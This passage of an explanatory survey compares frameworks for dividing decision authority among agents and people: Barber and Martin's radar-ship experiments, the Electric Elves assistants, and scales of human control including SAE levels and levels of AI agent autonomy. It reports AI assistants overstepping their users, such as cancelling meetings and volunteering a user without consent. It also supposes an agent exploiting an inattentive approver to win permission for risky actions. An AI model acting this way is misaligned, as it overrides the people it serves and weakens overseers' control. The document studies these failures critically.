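Other comparisons favoured partial centralisation. In *Asynchronous Partial Overlay*, a mediating method called APO clearly beat a distributed one called AWC in graph colouring and a sensor problem. APO used fewer cycles, messages and bytes, and it also took less running time, so its advantage held even when computation was counted. In *PC-DPOP*, Petcu, Faltings and Mailler observed that fully decentralised methods often need excessive communication on complex problems. They reported that their own partly centralised method was much more efficient than OptAPO, which is also partly centralised, in three kinds of problem. How a designer centralises a problem can evidently matter as much as whether they centralise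 it, just as a consensus group's performance can depend on how it picks a proposal.

Mixed control has also done well with robots. *Mixed Modes of Autonomy for Scalable Communication and Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (Bird, 2011) compares four designs for routing vehicles in open-pit mines, container terminals and warehouses: robots that don't communicate, robots that coordinate with one another, a central controller, and Bird's own "mixed mode". In the mixed mode, a central controller oversees the robots, but the system doesn't depend on it entirely, and performance declines gradually when communication fails. With larger numbers of robots, the mixed mode generally achieved significantly higher rates of effective robot use than the other three, and it used much less bandwidth. Bird designed it to cope with growing numbers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

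Unlike the mixed arrangements in the radar experiment, Bird's mixture combines central and local control over the same robots. The Texas scheme allows only one framework per goal, so if a robot lost contact with the central controller and finished its route alone, this would have to count as a change of framework.

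## How can agents change from one design to another while running?

A robot that loses its central controller can switch to deciding alone without consulting other agents. Most other changes of design involve several agents, all of which need to know who now decides and who must comply. Researchers call a system's ability to move decision authority between agents, or between agents and people, while it runs adjustable autonomy. Martin and Barber built a version for software agents only. They expected it to help when an agent or communication failed, or when an arrangement performed badly. For example, a group could exclude a failed member from its decisions, and followers that had stopped receiving orders could eventually take the initiative.

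### Agreeing on a new arrangement

Each ship's agent keeps its own record of the triple (D, G, C) that applies to each goal. To change design, the agents must all replace the current triple with the same new one. If ship 1's record listed it as master while ship 2's record listed the two as in consensus, ship 1 would send orders while ship 2 waited for a proposal to vote on.

Martin and Barber use a three-phase agreement to prevent this, with one agent managing the conversation:

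1. **Propose.** An agent sends the complete triple it wants to the other agents involved, which can make counter-proposals.
2. **Accept or reject.** Each agent works out how desirable the proposed arrangement is and answers accordingly.
3. **Confirm.** The agents learn whether the attempt has succeeded. If it has, each one enters the new triple in its own record.

The agreement can still go wrong if the radio fails just before ship 3 receives its confirmation. The other two ships may then act on the arrangement while ship 3 has no confirmation that it has joined. The agents assume that every confirmation has arrived, and they negotiate again if that proves false.

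The agents authorise the change themselves, without a person taking part at any stage, and every agent involved has to agree. For example, ship 1 cannot become master of ship 2 until ship 2 accepts the role of follower.

### When is a switch worthwhile?

An agent rates each possible new arrangement with a simple rule:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

The benefit is the expected improvement over the current arrangement, divided by the largest absolute value of expected performance. The cost is a weighted sum of the penalty for breaking the current commitment and the resources the change would use, such as radio bandwidth. Feasibility is 1 if the agent can communicate with all the others involved and 0 if it cannot. The agent tries to establish the arrangement with the highest rating, or keeps its current one if no rating is above zero.

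Martin and Barber express the strength of a commitment as a whole number from 0 to 4. In their experiments it was 1 for a framework with a single agent and 2 for a framework with several. Higher numbers make arrangements more stable because agents are less willing to leave them. The penalty for breaking a commitment exists only in the agents' calculations, so no ship hands anything over when it breaks one.

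This example uses invented numbers. Suppose ships deciding alone expect interference of 60, they would expect 36 in consensus, and the largest expected value is 80. The benefit of consensus is (60 − 36)/80 = 0.30. If the designer divides the penalty by its maximum of 4 and weights it by 0.4, giving up local autonomy subtracts 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10. If the messages subtract another 0.05, the desirability is 1 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.15, and the ships switch.

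If the radio is down, feasibility is 0, so the rating is also 0 and the ships continue to decide alone. Ships already in consensus when the radio fails can still separate, because a framework with only one agent needs no communication and its feasibility is still 1. Suppose they expect interference of 70 if they stay in consensus and 50 if each decides alone. The benefit of separating is 20/80 = 0.25, the penalty for leaving a group is 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.20, and there is no penalty for messages because none are sent.

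| Possible change | Radio | Feasibility | Benefit | Cost | Desirability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone → consensus | Working | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Switch |
| Deciding alone → consensus | Down | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | Stay |
| Consensus → deciding alone | Down | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Switch |

The table keeps the benefit of consensus at 0.30 even without a radio, to isolate the effect of feasibility. In practice, the benefit would fall too.

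### Leaving without permission

Agents need one another's agreement to form an arrangement, but any one of them can end it without permission by telling the others that it is no longer taking part. The agent that ends it bears the penalty alone.

This makes a master's authority rather weak. With the invented numbers above, ship 2 will follow ship 1 only until a feasible alternative looks better by more than 0.20 plus the penalty for any messages. A sailor who thinks an alternative is better than an order normally cannot leave the chain of command, and this difference would matter a great deal if the master were a human officer.

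The rule also works badly when the radio fails, since a ship that has lost contact cannot announce that it is leaving. Ship 2 might start deciding alone while ship 1 still recorded it as a follower. When contact returned, ship 1 could send orders under a framework ship 2 had abandoned, and the two would have to negotiate again.

### Does switching improve performance?

Martin and Barber tested the rule in 20 scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations drawn from the 72 in their first experiment. At each change, separate coin tosses reset the radio, the position sensing and the direction of interference, while the ships moved step by step outwards and back. The simulator also gave every radar a new random frequency each time, so the ships always had a new problem to solve. The ships could not predict when a change would come.

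For comparison, other groups of ships kept one of the five arrangements throughout, and another group switched at random to test whether change alone helped. The random group could not have existed outside a simulation, because ships that each picked an arrangement at random would never agree on one. In the simulation, the experimenters gave all the ships the same sequence of random numbers, so that they switched together without communicating.

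Ships that followed the rule had less interference than every other group, both on average and in each of the 20 scenarios. Groups of four to eight agents gave similar results.

These ships had a complete record of how every arrangement had performed in every situation, so they never had to discover which one was best. A group that changes arrangement abandons any solution it is still working on. This disruption could have cancelled out the gain from switching, but the experiment shows that it did not.

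Martin and Barber don't recommend such a record for real systems. They report that a simple rule base produced similar results in Martin's dissertation, so agents can work with far less prior knowledge. Somebody would still have to know which arrangement suits which conditions, and the agents would have to recognise those conditions, which could be hard for a ship that cannot sense where the others are.

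The coin tosses also disabled the radio about half the time, which again favoured local autonomy over the other fixed arrangements, but the ships that switched still did better. A fleet with reliable radios might gain much less by switching than by staying in consensus.

According to Martin and Barber, their conclusion applies to another system only if it meets three conditions. Its situation must change during normal operation, the changes must come slowly enough for the agents to respond and solve the problem, and the best arrangement must differ between situations by a useful margin. In the simulation, each situation lasted so much longer than the negotiations that Martin and Barber treated the delay as negligible. Ships whose radios cut in and out every few seconds might spend most of their time negotiating.

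### Delegation and uninvited help

When people are involved, authority often moves without formal agreement. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, analyse how a client hands a task to a contractor, either of which can be a person or a program.

In closed delegation the client specifies the task completely, as when an officer tells a ship's agent to move its radar to a particular frequency. In open delegation the client specifies only a result, such as low interference, and the contractor must work out how to achieve it. Many tasks fall in between. Clients often have to leave part of a task open because doing it well depends on current local knowledge they lack.

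A contractor gains autonomy as the client specifies less of the task and leaves it more decisions. It also gains autonomy if the client stops checking the result. The client can check the result itself, leave that to the contractor, ask a third agent to do it, or skip the check. An officer who stopped inspecting the interference readings would therefore increase the agent's autonomy on this account, but not on Barber and Martin's.

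The contractor can also change the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. The following table applies them to an officer who orders a move to a certain frequency to reduce interference.

| Level of help | What the contractor does | What the ship's agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Moves to that frequency |
| Overhelp | More than the client asked, without changing the plan | Moves there and warns the other ships to avoid it |
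| Critical help | Achieves the intended result in another way | Moves to a frequency that works better |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also does more | Moves to the better frequency and warns the other ships |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, and doesn't fully achieve the result requested | Stays put because the move would disrupt a rescue |

An agent that gives critical help takes over part of the decision. In the Texas notation, it has entered D without anyone proposing or accepting a new triple, and the officer may find out only afterwards.

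Falcone and Castelfranchi think that clients normally authorise this kind of initiative in advance, either explicitly or through a shared understanding that they will not object. Conflict arises when a client does object. The contractor's change may interfere with other parts of a plan that it knows nothing about, or the client may know that the alternative will not work. A client may also object simply because the contractor has exceeded its role. Falcone and Castelfranchi do not analyse this last kind of conflict, although it is the one that concerns who has the right to authorise a change.

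Falcone and Castelfranchi's model of levels was static, and they left its dynamics to later work. In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), they argue that an agent adjusts its own autonomy when it disagrees with how much the client trusts it. The agent may be more or less confident than the client, either in itself or in the circumstances. It can therefore hand a task back to an overconfident client, or do more than a cautious one asked.

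All this depends on the agent judging its own ability correctly. *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) describes an experiment with a robot that learned how far to trust its own predictions about a user, a safeguard that an earlier set of office assistants lacked. The experiment was designed to show that the robot could keep the user satisfied even as those predictions got worse.

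### The Electric Elves

From June to December 2000, about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants that ran day and night. The researchers called the system the Electric Elves and each person's assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for a presentation, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues recount in *Electric Elves* (2008) that the project began as a study of coordination among software agents and ran into several problems its designers had not anticipated, including adjustable autonomy.

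Each user's agent, called a Friday, often did not know where the user was or what the user intended. It could ask, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the first version, in which each Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers. One set predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked.

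If the rules told a Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether to start. The designers therefore added a time limit. After five minutes without an answer, the assistant made the decision itself. This improved matters, but several serious errors followed:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
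- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the annoyance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time limit expired.

In the cases with a time limit, the assistant had permission to act if the user didn't reply. Silence is poor evidence of consent, since the user may not have seen the message. The assistant also took control when it still lacked the information it had asked for.

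### Planning who decides next

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, instead of choosing once between asking and acting. In their notation, H means that the agent hands the decision to the human user, A means that the agent decides, and D means that it changes the team's arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. The original time limit is the strategy H(5)A, in which the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and then decides. A more careful strategy is HDHA, in which the agent asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, asks again, and decides only if there is still no answer.

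To compare strategies, they calculate the expected value of each one. If the quality of each party's decisions does not change over time, the value of asking the user and taking over after a time T is:

value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (1 − P(T)) × (Q_A − W(T))

Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty to the team for waiting until time t. p(t) is the probability density of the user's response time, and P(T) is the probability that the user answers by time T. The integral covers cases where the user answers in time, and the remaining term covers cases where the agent has to decide. Postponing has its own penalty but slows the growth of W.

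The formula helps explain why one fixed time limit failed. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as the model assumes, a five-minute wait brings an answer about 63% of the time on the office computer and only 8% on the handheld. A Friday with a five-minute limit would therefore make nearly all the decisions itself while its user was away from a computer.

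For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, acting at once and asking first both had a value of 14.6, and adding a postponement reduced it to 7.7. Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every setting, which agrees with the radar results for arrangements of ships.

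The new Fridays used a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best action in each possible state when the outcomes are uncertain. It covered about 2,800 states for each meeting, which combined details such as the time, the user's location and any earlier postponements. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, so an assistant could no longer move a meeting 50 times, as had happened before. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months, and for most users about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled. The assistants usually made at least half of the delays on their own.

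Scerri and colleagues report that the four kinds of serious error never recurred, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. The people who built the system and their colleagues used it daily, but no group used the old version over the same period. This is good evidence that the new method avoided known failures in that office, but weaker evidence of how well it would have worked for people unconnected with the project. Even these users adapted to their assistants, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

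Scerri and colleagues observe that the Texas group did not consider several transfers of control for a single decision. Under the Texas rule, the ships could change arrangement repeatedly, but they chose whichever one looked best at the time and did not plan for another agent failing to respond. With a transfer-of-control strategy, a consensus group could agree in advance that each ship should wait a set number of phases for the others' proposals and then tune its own radar.

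In the improved system, each Friday assistant still decided when to hand over control and when to take it back, but within limits set by its user. Users could forbid certain actions or require others. Some prohibited their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime or insisted on being asked whenever they were in the office at the time of a meeting. Scerri and colleagues combined ten such constraints from all the users, which ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible states but still left the assistant many choices. Each user could restrict only their own Friday. The coworkers whose meetings it moved had no say in its authority, and their time counted only as a cost in its calculations.

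## How do scales of human control differ from this classification?

Scales of human control describe one person and one machine, and rank differences such as when the machine has to ask before acting. In the Electric Elves, for example, each user could decide this for their software assistant, called Friday. The Texas labels apply to any group of agents and don't distinguish people from programs.

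### Ten ways to share a decision

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles. It ranks the ways a person and a computer can share a single decision, from finding the options to reporting the result.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Finds the options and chooses |
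| 2 | Helps to find the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in good time | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports | Receives the report |
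| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | May receive a report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | May receive a report |

Suppose an officer and a computer share the choice of a ship's radar frequency. At level 2, the computer lists possible frequencies and the officer picks one. At level 5, the computer picks a frequency but changes nothing until the officer approves. At level 6, it retunes the radar unless the officer objects in time. At level 7, it retunes the radar and then tells the officer. The first Fridays worked roughly at level 6 when they acted after five minutes without an answer.

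The ten steps measure different things. Up to level 6, the person gradually loses influence over the choice. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always makes the whole decision, and only the person's access to information about it changes. Those three levels would be identical in the Texas classification because withholding a report doesn't change who decides, although the difference still matters to an officer who has to notice a mistake.

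A single system can also have several levels. A computer that retunes the radar and then reports, but needs permission to switch it off, is at level 7 for the first decision and level 5 for the second. The Texas labels similarly apply to each goal separately.

### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept a ten-step scale for decisions but placed it within a wider model. They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The following table applies the model to the radar officer.

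| Function | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The officer points the sensors and reads them | The computer highlights signals that may matter, and the officer can see the rest | The officer sees only the signals that the computer selects |
| Analysing information | The officer estimates the interference | The computer predicts the ships' positions, and the officer works out the effect | The officer receives a finished interference score |
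| Selecting an action | The officer chooses the frequency | The officer approves or refuses the computer's choice | The officer has no part in the choice |
| Carrying it out | The officer retunes the radar by hand | The officer presses one key to start an automatic sequence | The officer does nothing |

A ship could therefore have automatic sensing and analysis while its officer chose and entered every frequency by hand. The officer would hold all the decision authority but depend on the computer for information. If the computer left out a signal, the officer might choose badly without knowing why. The Texas labels don't reflect this dependence, because Barber and Martin set aside influence over beliefs when they defined autonomy.

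Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so their main criteria were its effects on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Other researchers have studied these effects in experiments with people working at different levels of automation. Their secondary criteria were how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could cause. Designers cannot use the model to describe how several machines divide authority among themselves.

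### Levels of driving automation

The engineering standards body SAE International publishes a separate scale for cars. The current edition, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. They rank the roles of the person and the system in the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed and watching the road from moment to moment, but not choosing a destination. The levels also depend on who must respond when the system can't continue, which SAE calls the fallback.

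At level 0, the driver does all the driving. The car may still have automatic emergency braking, which SAE leaves out of the scale because it intervenes only momentarily. A level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A level 2 feature controls both, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to act at once.

At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The person may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system prompts them or something in the vehicle has obviously failed. SAE assumes that a qualified person is available to do this at level 3 but not at levels 4 and 5, according to FAME's online glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025). A level 4 system handles the fallback itself within the area and conditions for which its developers built it. Level 5 has no such limits, so the person can always be a passenger.

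*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how the scale began with common terms for the technology and expanded to recognise human roles. The human's role changes especially sharply between levels 2 and 3. In a 2021 interview with the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, a member of the team behind the standard said that they had tried to draw "a very bright line" there, and rejected the term "Level 2-Plus" because someone in the driver's seat either has to supervise the car or doesn't.

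Chinese carmakers advertised "L2.9" systems, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. In 2026, China's industry ministry issued mandatory standards that take effect in January 2027 for level 2 and in July 2027 for levels 3 and 4. Carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility for accidents at levels 3 and 4, so a system's level affects who is liable for a crash as well as who should have been watching the road.

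A level describes the role that a system's design gives to a person, whether or not the person performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. City News Service describes a fatal case from October 2025, in which a car in a driver-assistance mode failed to detect a broken-down trailer and hit it, killing three members of a family. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators mainly blamed the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. The system's level stayed the same during those 13 seconds, even though the driver was not providing the supervision it required.

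A car at a high level may also depend on people who are not in it. The 2021 edition added terms for remote support (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) has since published guidance on training remote assistants for vehicles at levels 4 and 5. An empty driver's seat therefore doesn't show that a car is operating without human help.

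The SAE levels don't describe relations between vehicles. Three driverless lorries travelling together could all be at level 4 whether two of them take their speed from the third, all three set a common speed by vote, or each sets its own.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for software agents that use AI models to carry out tasks. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without involving its user. Each of the five levels corresponds to a role for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

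To show that developers can choose the level, they describe the same agent in all five roles. It always has the same model and the same tools, which let it browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
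| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code when the user wants help | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Gives advice, requests changes and can pause the work, but may be unable to take over |
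| 4 | Approver | Chooses its own data and methods, and asks for a password or for approval of the report's format | Supplies what is missing and approves or rejects consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report without help | Can read a log of its activity and use an emergency off-switch |

Approval ranks much higher on Feng and colleagues' scale than on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. Sheridan and Verplank put it at level 5 of 10, where the computer needs permission for the action it has selected. Feng and colleagues put an approver at level 4 of 5 because the agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or reaches an action that needs consent. An agent that must consult its user before every action has a low level of autonomy, even if it does so by requesting approval. A designer who says only that "a human approves the agent's actions" therefore leaves out how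 many actions need approval.

Feng and colleagues argue mainly that autonomy can be a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a highly capable agent ask before each step, or let a less capable one work unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task. This resembles Johnson and colleagues' distinction between a robot's ability to do a task and its freedom in doing it, but in Feng and colleagues' account the developer deliberately sets that freedom.

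They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may run calculations all day without supervision and so have high autonomy. An agent with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback. Restricting an agent's tools and requiring it to consult someone are therefore two different ways to control it.

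The claim is more convincing for what developers allow an agent to do than for what users can safely leave to it. If an agent can't read an important article or repair its own code, its user will have to step in, even if its developers intended the user to be less involved. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. They deny only that a more capable agent must be more autonomous, and their example supports that narrower claim.

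They also leave several problems with human control unsolved. An approver may lose interest and accept every request without reading it, and an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit this to get permission for risky actions. An agent may also fail to recognise that an action is consequential, and so never ask for approval. At level 4, the user's control depends on the agent's judgement about when to ask.

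Feng and colleagues use the word "user" for any person or AI agent that makes the initial request. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user. If the chatbot directed every step of the medical agent's work, the medical agent would be at level 1, even though the person might see none of those steps. A low level on this scale, like a Texas label, can therefore mean control by another machine.

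### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, instructions and tools in a particular environment. The process would work as follows:

1. The developer gives an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent will not exceed a certain level.
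2. The body tests the agent privately.
3. If the evidence holds up, the body issues a certificate, which other developers and agents can read. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a better case.
4. The developer applies again if the agent or its environment changes, for example if the agent gains a tool that can alter a database.

A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues mention the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as possible examples.

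Certificates could help evaluators decide what to examine. Evaluators might concentrate on long-term planning for an agent at level 4 or 5, and on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback at level 2 or 3. Certificates could also help developers assemble teams. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign work, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that the team would be hard to steer or audit.

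A lower level does not always mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so only after one simple approval from its user. The two agents pose similar risks, but a test of what each can do without help would make the level 4 agent look much safer than it is.

One proposed way to determine an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a user gives it the kind of help that belongs to level 4, then level 3, and so on until it reaches that rate. This could take five rounds for a level 1 agent, so evaluators may start from the level they expect and move up or down.

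This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An agent that never asks for permission and often gets its tasks wrong would fail the first round and might succeed only with a great deal of help, so it would receive a low level. But its developers would have placed no restriction on it, and outside the test it might keep making mistakes without consulting anyone. A certificate meant to limit what an agent does alone would require testing both whether the agent stops and asks and how much help it needs.

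### Combining the two classifications

The Texas labels and the scales of human control describe different relations, so most combinations of the two are possible. In the next table, the label depends on which agents work out and select the actions. A person who can only approve or refuse an action does not count as one of them.

| Design | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| Command-driven | Two simulated ships retune their radars when the agent on a third ship orders them to | An undersea robot arm makes only the movements that its operator directs |
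| True consensus | Three simulated ships vote on their frequencies and follow the result | The same three ships vote, but an officer must approve each winning plan |
| Locally autonomous | A spacecraft's control unit turns its solar panels towards the sun | A coding agent plans its own work but needs its user's approval for each command it runs |

The simulated ships come from Martin and Barber's experiments, which included no people. The approving officer is an addition to their design. The solar panels come from *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025). When a sensor detects a drop in the panels' current, a controller turns them to a better angle without continual interaction from outside. The coding agent is an example of Feng and colleagues' capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

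A system can be command-driven without being under human control. The command-driven ships always follow orders, but no person gives or approves them, and making the ships more command-driven wouldn't increase human control if the commander were another machine. The coding agent takes no orders from other programs, but it can't run any command without a person.

The coding agent's label depends on whether approving a decision counts as taking part in it. Barber and Martin define autonomy as freedom from intervention in decisions, and a user who refuses a command is clearly intervening. If that user counts as a deciding agent, the coding agent is not locally autonomous for the goal of finishing the program. It may still be locally autonomous for the narrower goal of working out what to propose, because nobody else takes part in that. The same question arises for the officer who approves the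 ships' votes.

If people do count as deciding agents, a machine cannot be locally autonomous for any action that a person chooses, which at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale is every action. It also follows that when a machine is locally autonomous for a goal, no person helps decide how to pursue it, although someone may be watching or receiving reports.

Knowing that a machine is command-driven doesn't establish whether a person controls it, because its commander may be a human or a machine. Knowing that no person takes part in a decision doesn't establish how the machines make it, because one may decide for the whole group, several may vote, or each may decide for itself. A system can also change on one classification without changing on the other. For example, the three ships could replace a master with a vote while the officer continued to approve every plan, or the officer could stop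 approving plans while ship 1 remained master.

### Taxonomies with several dimensions

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) describes early systems of language-model agents working together along several dimensions at once. Its taxonomy has three levels of autonomy. Agents in a static system follow rules that its designers fixed in advance, those in an adaptive system can make adjustments within a framework the designers provided, and those in a self-organising system can arrange their own work.

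A second scale measures how far users can influence the system. They may have no influence, set preferences before it starts, or give feedback while it runs. Händler calls this alignment, although the word usually refers to whether an AI system's behaviour matches human intentions or values. The two scales produce nine combinations. In "user-responsive autonomy", which is highest on both, the agents organise themselves and the user can correct them as they work. Sheridan and Verplank's scale cannot represent this combination, because on it the person's influence over a decision falls as the computer's role grows.

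Händler applied the nine combinations to 12 aspects of a system's design, which gave 108 options, and used them to classify seven systems of the time, including AutoGPT and MetaGPT. The matrix remains a useful example of treating user control separately from the agents' freedom. However, Händler uses "autonomy" to mean independence from designers' rules, not from other agents. A fleet with a permanent master and a fleet with a fixed voting procedure would both count as static, even though their Texas labels differ.

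Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, is closer to the Texas classification. Moore, an independent researcher, compares systems along five dimensions:

- **Control:** whether authority is central, spread among the agents, or a mixture of both.
- **Information:** whether it flows down from leaders, up from followers, or between equals.
- **Roles:** whether designers fix them or they emerge during operation.
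- **Time:** whether some agents plan further ahead than others.
- **Communication:** whether the links between agents stay the same or change.

In the contract net protocol, for example, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. Control of that task is central, but information flows in both directions, and another agent may manage the next task. A single label such as "master" would leave out most of this. It would also obscure that the consensus and master designs in the radar experiment differed in information as well as control.

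Moore discusses human supervisors at the top of some hierarchies, but none of the five dimensions measures how much control they have. Händler's matrix measures the user's influence but does not show which agents command which. Suppose three ships vote on each plan and a human officer must approve it. A designer would need Moore's control dimension to describe the vote and Händler's alignment scale to describe the officer's role.

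## Where does a human overseer fit among the agents?

Barber and Martin counted people as agents, so a designer might hope to describe the approving officer in the Texas notation alone. Their diagram of the influences on an agent has one box for all "Other Agents (Including Humans)". Their slides show a network of decision-makers that includes people with their own goals, programs that assist people, and programs that run fully automatically.

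In the 2000 demonstration of the group's software by Barber and colleagues, a user could set up scenarios and inject unexpected events from outside, or join the agents as a decision-maker and plan with their help. Neither role is that of an overseer who watches the agents decide and steps in when a decision is bad.

### Why oversight left the definition

Barber and Martin removed both "oversight" and "control" from their definition of autonomy, because any "actionable" form of either would require intervening in decisions about goals and tasks.

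There is a good argument against giving acts of oversight a separate entry in the notation. If an officer watches ship 1 but never intervenes, the ship pursues its goal just as it would unwatched. If the officer orders a different frequency, that order is already an assigned task, so a separate entry would count it twice. Using the same terms for people and programs also lets a group move authority between them without changing the notation. The slides list possible reasons for such a move, including a person's death, an agent's failure to keep its agreements, and a shortage of time.

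However, an overseer may matter because of a power they have not used. The notation can represent some unused powers. For example, a master whose radars are all free of interference sends no orders, but it stays in D, the set of deciding agents, because it still has the right to decide. An officer's unused right to stop the ships could be recorded in a similar way, but the triple has no set for it, since D covers only the right to decide how to pursue a goal.

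The definition also leaves out what the overseer knows. All three of Barber and Martin's kinds of intervention go from other agents to the agent in question. Reports from a ship to its officer go the other way, so under this definition they don't affect the ship's level of autonomy, even though the officer can't oversee the ship without them.

### Why the experiments had no people

Martin and Barber point out that many systems need human supervision, including Mars rovers, life support on long space flights, oil refineries and scheduling assistants. Autonomy in these systems frees people from work that is long, tedious, dangerous, costly or prone to error. But the designers still want people to be able to assign new tasks, override the system for safety or preference, and repair or calibrate it.

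In systems that combine people and software agents, safety, trust and differences in ability are already reasons to adjust who decides. Martin and Barber wanted to show that better performance could be a sufficient reason by itself, so they removed the other reasons by using identical software agents and no people.

That is sound experimental design, but it limits what can be concluded from the results. The simulator measured only interference, so an officer who approved each plan would have appeared only as a delay. If an officer took ten processing phases to approve a change, average interference would rise, and the measure would not reflect any dangerous plan the officer refused. Ships did better by rearranging authority among themselves, but this is therefore no evidence that they should be free to rearrange a person's authority.

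### Four places for an officer

Suppose an officer, H, is responsible for the three ships. The table below gives the closest triple for each of four roles the officer might have, where G is the set of the three ships' goals, {g1, g2, g3}.

| Officer's role | Closest triple (D, G, C) | Officer's label | What the triple leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | ({H}, G, {1, 2, 3}) | Master | Nothing about who decides |
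| Equal member of a consensus | ({H, 1, 2, 3}, G, {H, 1, 2, 3}) | True consensus | Nothing about who decides |
| Approver with a veto | ({H, 1, 2, 3}, G, {1, 2, 3}) | None | The officer can refuse a plan but can't write one |
| Monitor who can stop the ships | ({1, 2, 3}, G, {1, 2, 3}) | None | The officer |

The role of master fits without difficulty. The officer chooses all the frequencies and the ships are command-driven.

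An officer could also take the consensus role, but might well refuse its terms. True consensus requires the officer to be in C as well as D, so an officer who votes must also be bound by the result. The three ships could outvote the officer three to one, and the officer would then have to accept any task the winning plan assigned.

The approver, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate user role, is harder to represent. Leaving H out of the triple makes the ships look like an ordinary consensus group with nobody above them. If we add H to D, as in the table, the officer appears to help write the plans, and the triple would be the same if the ships could outvote the officer.

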